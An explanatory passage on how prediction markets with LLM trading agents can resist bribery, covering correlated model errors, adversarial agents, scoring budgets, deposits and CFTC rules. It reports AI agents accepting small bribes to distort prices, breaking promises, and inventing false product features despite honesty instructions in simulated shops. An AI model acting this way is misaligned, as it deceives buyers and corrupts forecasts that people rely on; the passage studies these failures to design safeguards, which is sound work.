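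### More traders, and traders who share a model

Adding traders makes bribery more expensive if they have the same information. If five traders all believe the probability is 0.90, the payer must stop all five from correcting the price, and each could make $79.42 by correcting it. If each trader instead has a different piece of information, the others can't replace what a bribed trader withholds.

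When agents accept almost any sum, the hope is that at least one refuses. If each of five agents independently refuses 20% of offers, the chance that at least one refuses is 67%. If all five are copies of one model and always give the same answer, the chance is 20%.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* measures how similarly copies of a model forecast. Ten Llama 3.1 8B agents traded in an LMSR with b = 100 on questions with one true and one false answer. Each started with $100 and carried its balance from one question to the next over 50 questions. The agents stated an answer and a confidence level, and software turned these into bets.

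Ten honest agents picked the right answer 67.6% of the time, slightly less than the 70.2% for one agent working alone. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means the agents always fail on the same questions. By a standard formula, ten such agents are equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.70), or about 1.4, independent forecasters. Using 40 agents made no clear difference.

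Factual errors by agents running different models had a correlation of about 0.40, which makes ten such agents worth about 2.2 independent forecasters. Training on preferences between answers seems to be a major cause of the similarity. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, a family of open models, this training raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. Copies of a model also seem likely to accept the same bribes if they receive the same offer, but the experiment didn't test this because it measured only shared factual errors.

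The experiment also replaced some honest traders with adversaries. The table compares the market with a debate in which the same kinds of agents exchanged arguments before answering.

| Adversaries among ten agents | Correct in the market | Correct in the debate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 67.6% | 74.0% |
| 5 | 59.2% | 67.3% |
| 8 | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 9 | 59.6% | 44.0% |

The debate did better with few adversaries, but the market held up better when they were in the majority. This may be partly because adversaries who bet against the right answer lose money, which leaves them less to bet on later questions. The adversaries were also unreliable, since their errors had a correlation of −0.33 with those of the honest agents, while consistently choosing the opposite answer would have produced about −0.70.

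These adversaries were following instructions and nobody paid them, so the results suggest only what might happen once a payer has persuaded a given share of traders to distort the price.

Accuracy with eight adversaries rose from 55% to 77% in the version where software cancelled their bets if the true answer's price was above 0.65. A market operator couldn't use this rule, because it requires knowing the true answer and which traders are adversaries.

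### Hiding trades and averaging prices

If a payer can't check what a trader did, a profit-maximising trader can take the money and trade honestly. A payer who expects this won't make the offer. But on Polymarket, anyone can see what each wallet trades, so a trader can prove compliance by telling the payer which wallet they use.

An operator could make bribery harder by executing orders in batches and publishing only the resulting price. The payer could still offer a bounty for a low price, but whether the trader collected it would also depend on other traders' orders. If the trader sees a 50% chance that the price will end up low enough, the bounty threshold doubles to $158.83.

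Hiding trading details does not stop an agent that takes $5 and keeps its word. It may help with agents that break their promises, as several did in Andon Labs' vending-machine tests. But it also deprives honest observers of the information that helped Tila and Porter's forecasters see through manipulation.

Averaging the price over time helps protect a decision that would otherwise depend on the closing price. Suppose a company uses the average of ten hourly prices, and honest traders restore the price to 0.90 after each reading. One push to 0.30 lowers the average only to 0.84, so a payer who wants an average of 0.30 needs ten pushes. If nobody corrects the first push, the price stays at 0.30 and averaging adds nothing to the payer's cost.

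Averaging also makes small, steady distortions more attractive. Pushing the price to 0.84 before each of the ten readings moves the average as much as a single push to 0.30, but costs a profit-maximising trader $15.09 in total instead of $79.42. A price of 0.84 is also less likely to look wrong to other traders.

### Paying experts whom somebody else may bribe

A patron can outbid the payer by offering larger rewards for accuracy. In *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, Wüthrich, York and Parkes work out how large those rewards must be. In their example, a city asks a group of experts for the probability of a severe flood within five years. It then invests $30 million in flood barriers, plus $100 million times the experts' average answer. A construction company earns 5 cents for every dollar invested and can promise experts a share of each dollar.

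Once the city knows whether there was a flood, it pays each expert for accuracy out of a fixed budget. The payment rule makes misreporting most costly where the decision is most sensitive to the answers. Here the decision is equally sensitive everywhere, and with n experts and a total budget β, an expert who answers r receives

- β/(3n) × (1 + r − r²/2) if there is a flood, and
- β/(3n) × (1 − r²/2) if there isn't.

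With 20 experts and a budget of $5 million, an expert who answers 0.90 gets about $124,600 after a flood and $49,600 otherwise. Experts maximise their expected payment by reporting their true beliefs. But as in an LMSR, a small lie lowers the expected payment very little, so even a small bribe has some effect.

Suppose the company offers one expert a tenth of a cent for each dollar invested. The expert's best response is to raise their answer by 6 percentage points, which increases the investment by $300,000 and earns the company $15,000. But the company has to pay the expert for every dollar of the whole investment, so it owes at least $30,000. A smaller offer doesn't help, because the company's gain shrinks along with the bribe.

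If the budget were $1 million, the same offer could raise the answer by 30 percentage points. If all the experts believe the answer is 0.20, that would increase the investment from $50 million to $51.5 million. The company would gain $75,000 and pay $51,500, so the bribe would be profitable.

Wüthrich and colleagues prove that in this example, a budget of $100 million divided by the number of experts is always enough to make every expert answer truthfully. That is $5 million for 20 experts and $1 million for 100. The result assumes that the experts maximise expected income and that the company bribes only when bribing is profitable. The city doesn't need to know what information the experts have. More generally, the required budget grows with the briber's gain and with the sensitivity of the decision to the answers.

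The guarantee depends on the form of the bribe. In the model, the company pays a share of the whole investment, including the $30 million that the city would spend anyway. If the company could see individual answers, it could instead offer a fixed sum for a false one. Even with the $5 million budget, raising an answer by 6 points costs an expert only $150 on average and earns the company $15,000. To prevent this, the city would have to keep individual answers secret, and even then the company might offer a share of only the investment above some level.

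The guarantee also doesn't cover an agent that accepts almost any sum. If a $5 bribe gets one of 20 agents to answer 1 instead of 0.20, the investment rises by $4 million and the company gains $200,000. With 100 agents, the gain falls to $40,000, which is still 8,000 times the bribe.

No payment rule can completely prevent misreporting by experts who have their own stake in the decision, such as owning land that would lose value if the city built barriers. Bribery is easier to prevent because the briber has to pay for it. Wüthrich and colleagues also show that all-or-nothing decisions are especially vulnerable to misreporting by experts with such stakes. If the investment jumps by $100 million at some cut-off, misreporting can shift it by at least $6.25 million, however much the city pays its experts. A company that cancels a product when a forecast falls below 0.30 creates a similar cut-off.

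### Penalties that agents notice

A market could require traders to leave a deposit and confiscate it if they take a bribe. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) analyzes such a deposit for sellers who can pass off poor goods as good ones. In its example, honest selling earns 4 units, while cheating earns 6 but forfeits a deposit of 8 if the seller is caught. Honest selling therefore earns more on average when the chance of detection exceeds one in four.

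The same calculation works for a bounty. A trader who accepts $100 to leave the price at 0.30 comes out $20.58 ahead after the trading loss. With a 10% chance of detection, a deposit of about $206 is enough to make refusal the better choice, even if the trader keeps the bounty. An agent that takes $5 for the same push has already overlooked a trading loss much larger than its bounty, so it might overlook the deposit too.

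Evidence from simulated online shops suggests that language models can overlook penalties. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), four models wrote product listings in competition with other sellers. Between 63% and 80% of the features they added to attract buyers were false, even though their prompts told them to be honest.

The simulated platform couldn't check these claims. It had only customer complaints, some of them mistaken. When a seller's complaints exceeded the level expected from honest sellers, the platform lowered the seller's rating, which reduced sales. The penalty was harsher for highly rated sellers because customers were less likely to question their claims. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this system, compared with 91% under a flat penalty for every complaint.

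The penalty alone barely changed how often the models invented features. Yang and colleagues then added a short note whenever a seller's rating fell, telling the model to watch its rating and sales and reconsider anything that might have reduced them. When the models kept this note in memory, the share of false features fell by 57 percentage points for Gemma-3-27B and 62 for Llama-3.3-70B, the two open-weight models. It fell by 17 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 34 for Gemini-2.5-Flash, both of which had invented less to begin with. A general note that didn't mention ratings or sales had almost no effect.

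Yang and colleagues conclude that the models became honest out of self-interest, because they stopped lying only when it lost them sales. But when the note appeared in every round, models became more honest even if lying carried no penalty. The wording of the note may therefore explain much of the change. Explaining the penalty in the prompt was less effective, and about half of the added features were still false.

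For a prediction market, this suggests telling an agent about its loss soon after a bribed trade, instead of relying on it to anticipate the loss. Detecting the bribe would be difficult, because a losing trade is weak evidence of dishonesty. An honest trader who bets on events it correctly believes are 90% likely will still lose about one time in ten. As with mistaken complaints, the operator would have to tolerate some losing trades to avoid punishing honest traders.

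### Limits on messages and payments

The most direct way to protect an agent that accepts almost any offer is to keep offers from reaching it. Its owner could let it read market data but not messages from strangers, and could block deposits into its account from outside the market. Blocking payments alone may not be enough, since Margolin's silver trader sometimes cooperated with a rival bank that paid it nothing. Blocking messages would also make the agent's forecasts worse if it needs news or other traders' comments to forecast well.

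These limits do little against a person who compares payoffs, because a payer can contact that person elsewhere and pay in cash. If an agent's owner compares payoffs, the payer can bribe the owner to change the agent's instructions.

Exchanges also pay traders, sometimes in ways that make bribery cheaper. If an exchange refunded all trading losses, a trader who believes the probability is 0.90 could no longer lose money by pushing the price from 0.50 to 0.30. The threshold bribe would fall from $79.42 to about $59. Even without a bribe, the trader would have reason to push the price well past 0.90, because they would keep any gains and bear no losses.

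The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, proposed rules for marketing and trading incentives on 3 December 2026. According to Coin Insider's *CFTC Proposes Marketing and Trading Incentive Rules*, the agency said that refunds of losses, guaranteed profits and rewards for meeting aggressive trading targets could lead to manipulation.

### The law on manipulation

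US commodities law and the CFTC's anti-fraud rules prohibit manipulation, although no statute defines the term (Macey and Enriques, *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*, 2026). In March 2026, the CFTC asked exchanges to consult it before opening markets that might be easy to manipulate (Bloomberg Government, *CFTC Offers First Guidance on Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, 2026). In November, it published new reporting rules with guidance on information that identifies traders (The National Law Review, *CFTC Finalizes Event-Contract Data Reporting Rule*, 2026). Better records could make detection more likely and so raise the bounty that a profit-maximising trader would want.

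On 4 December 2026, the CFTC approved a rule on which contracts it can block as contrary to the public interest. The Block's *CFTC moves to cement sports betting oversight with public interest rule* (2026) reports that the rule covers contracts related to terrorism, assassination, war and gaming, and takes effect in 60 days. The June proposal, the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), listed threats to market integrity as one factor to consider. Courts are still deciding how far individual states can regulate these markets as gambling.

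Macey and Enriques argue that regulators should worry less about people who push prices by trading, because they usually lose money to traders who correct the prices. That argument is weaker when someone outside the market covers the loss. In Choo, Kaplan and Zultan's experiment, manipulators bore their own trading losses and still came out well ahead because the payment for misleading managers was so large.

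Their main proposal is to keep exchanges from listing contracts that one person or a small group can settle, such as whether a chief executive will say a certain word on an earnings call. The head of one large cryptocurrency exchange read out all the words that people had bet on. If an exchange doesn't list such a contract, traders there can't profit from it, whether the person who controls the outcome would want $5 or $500 to change it.
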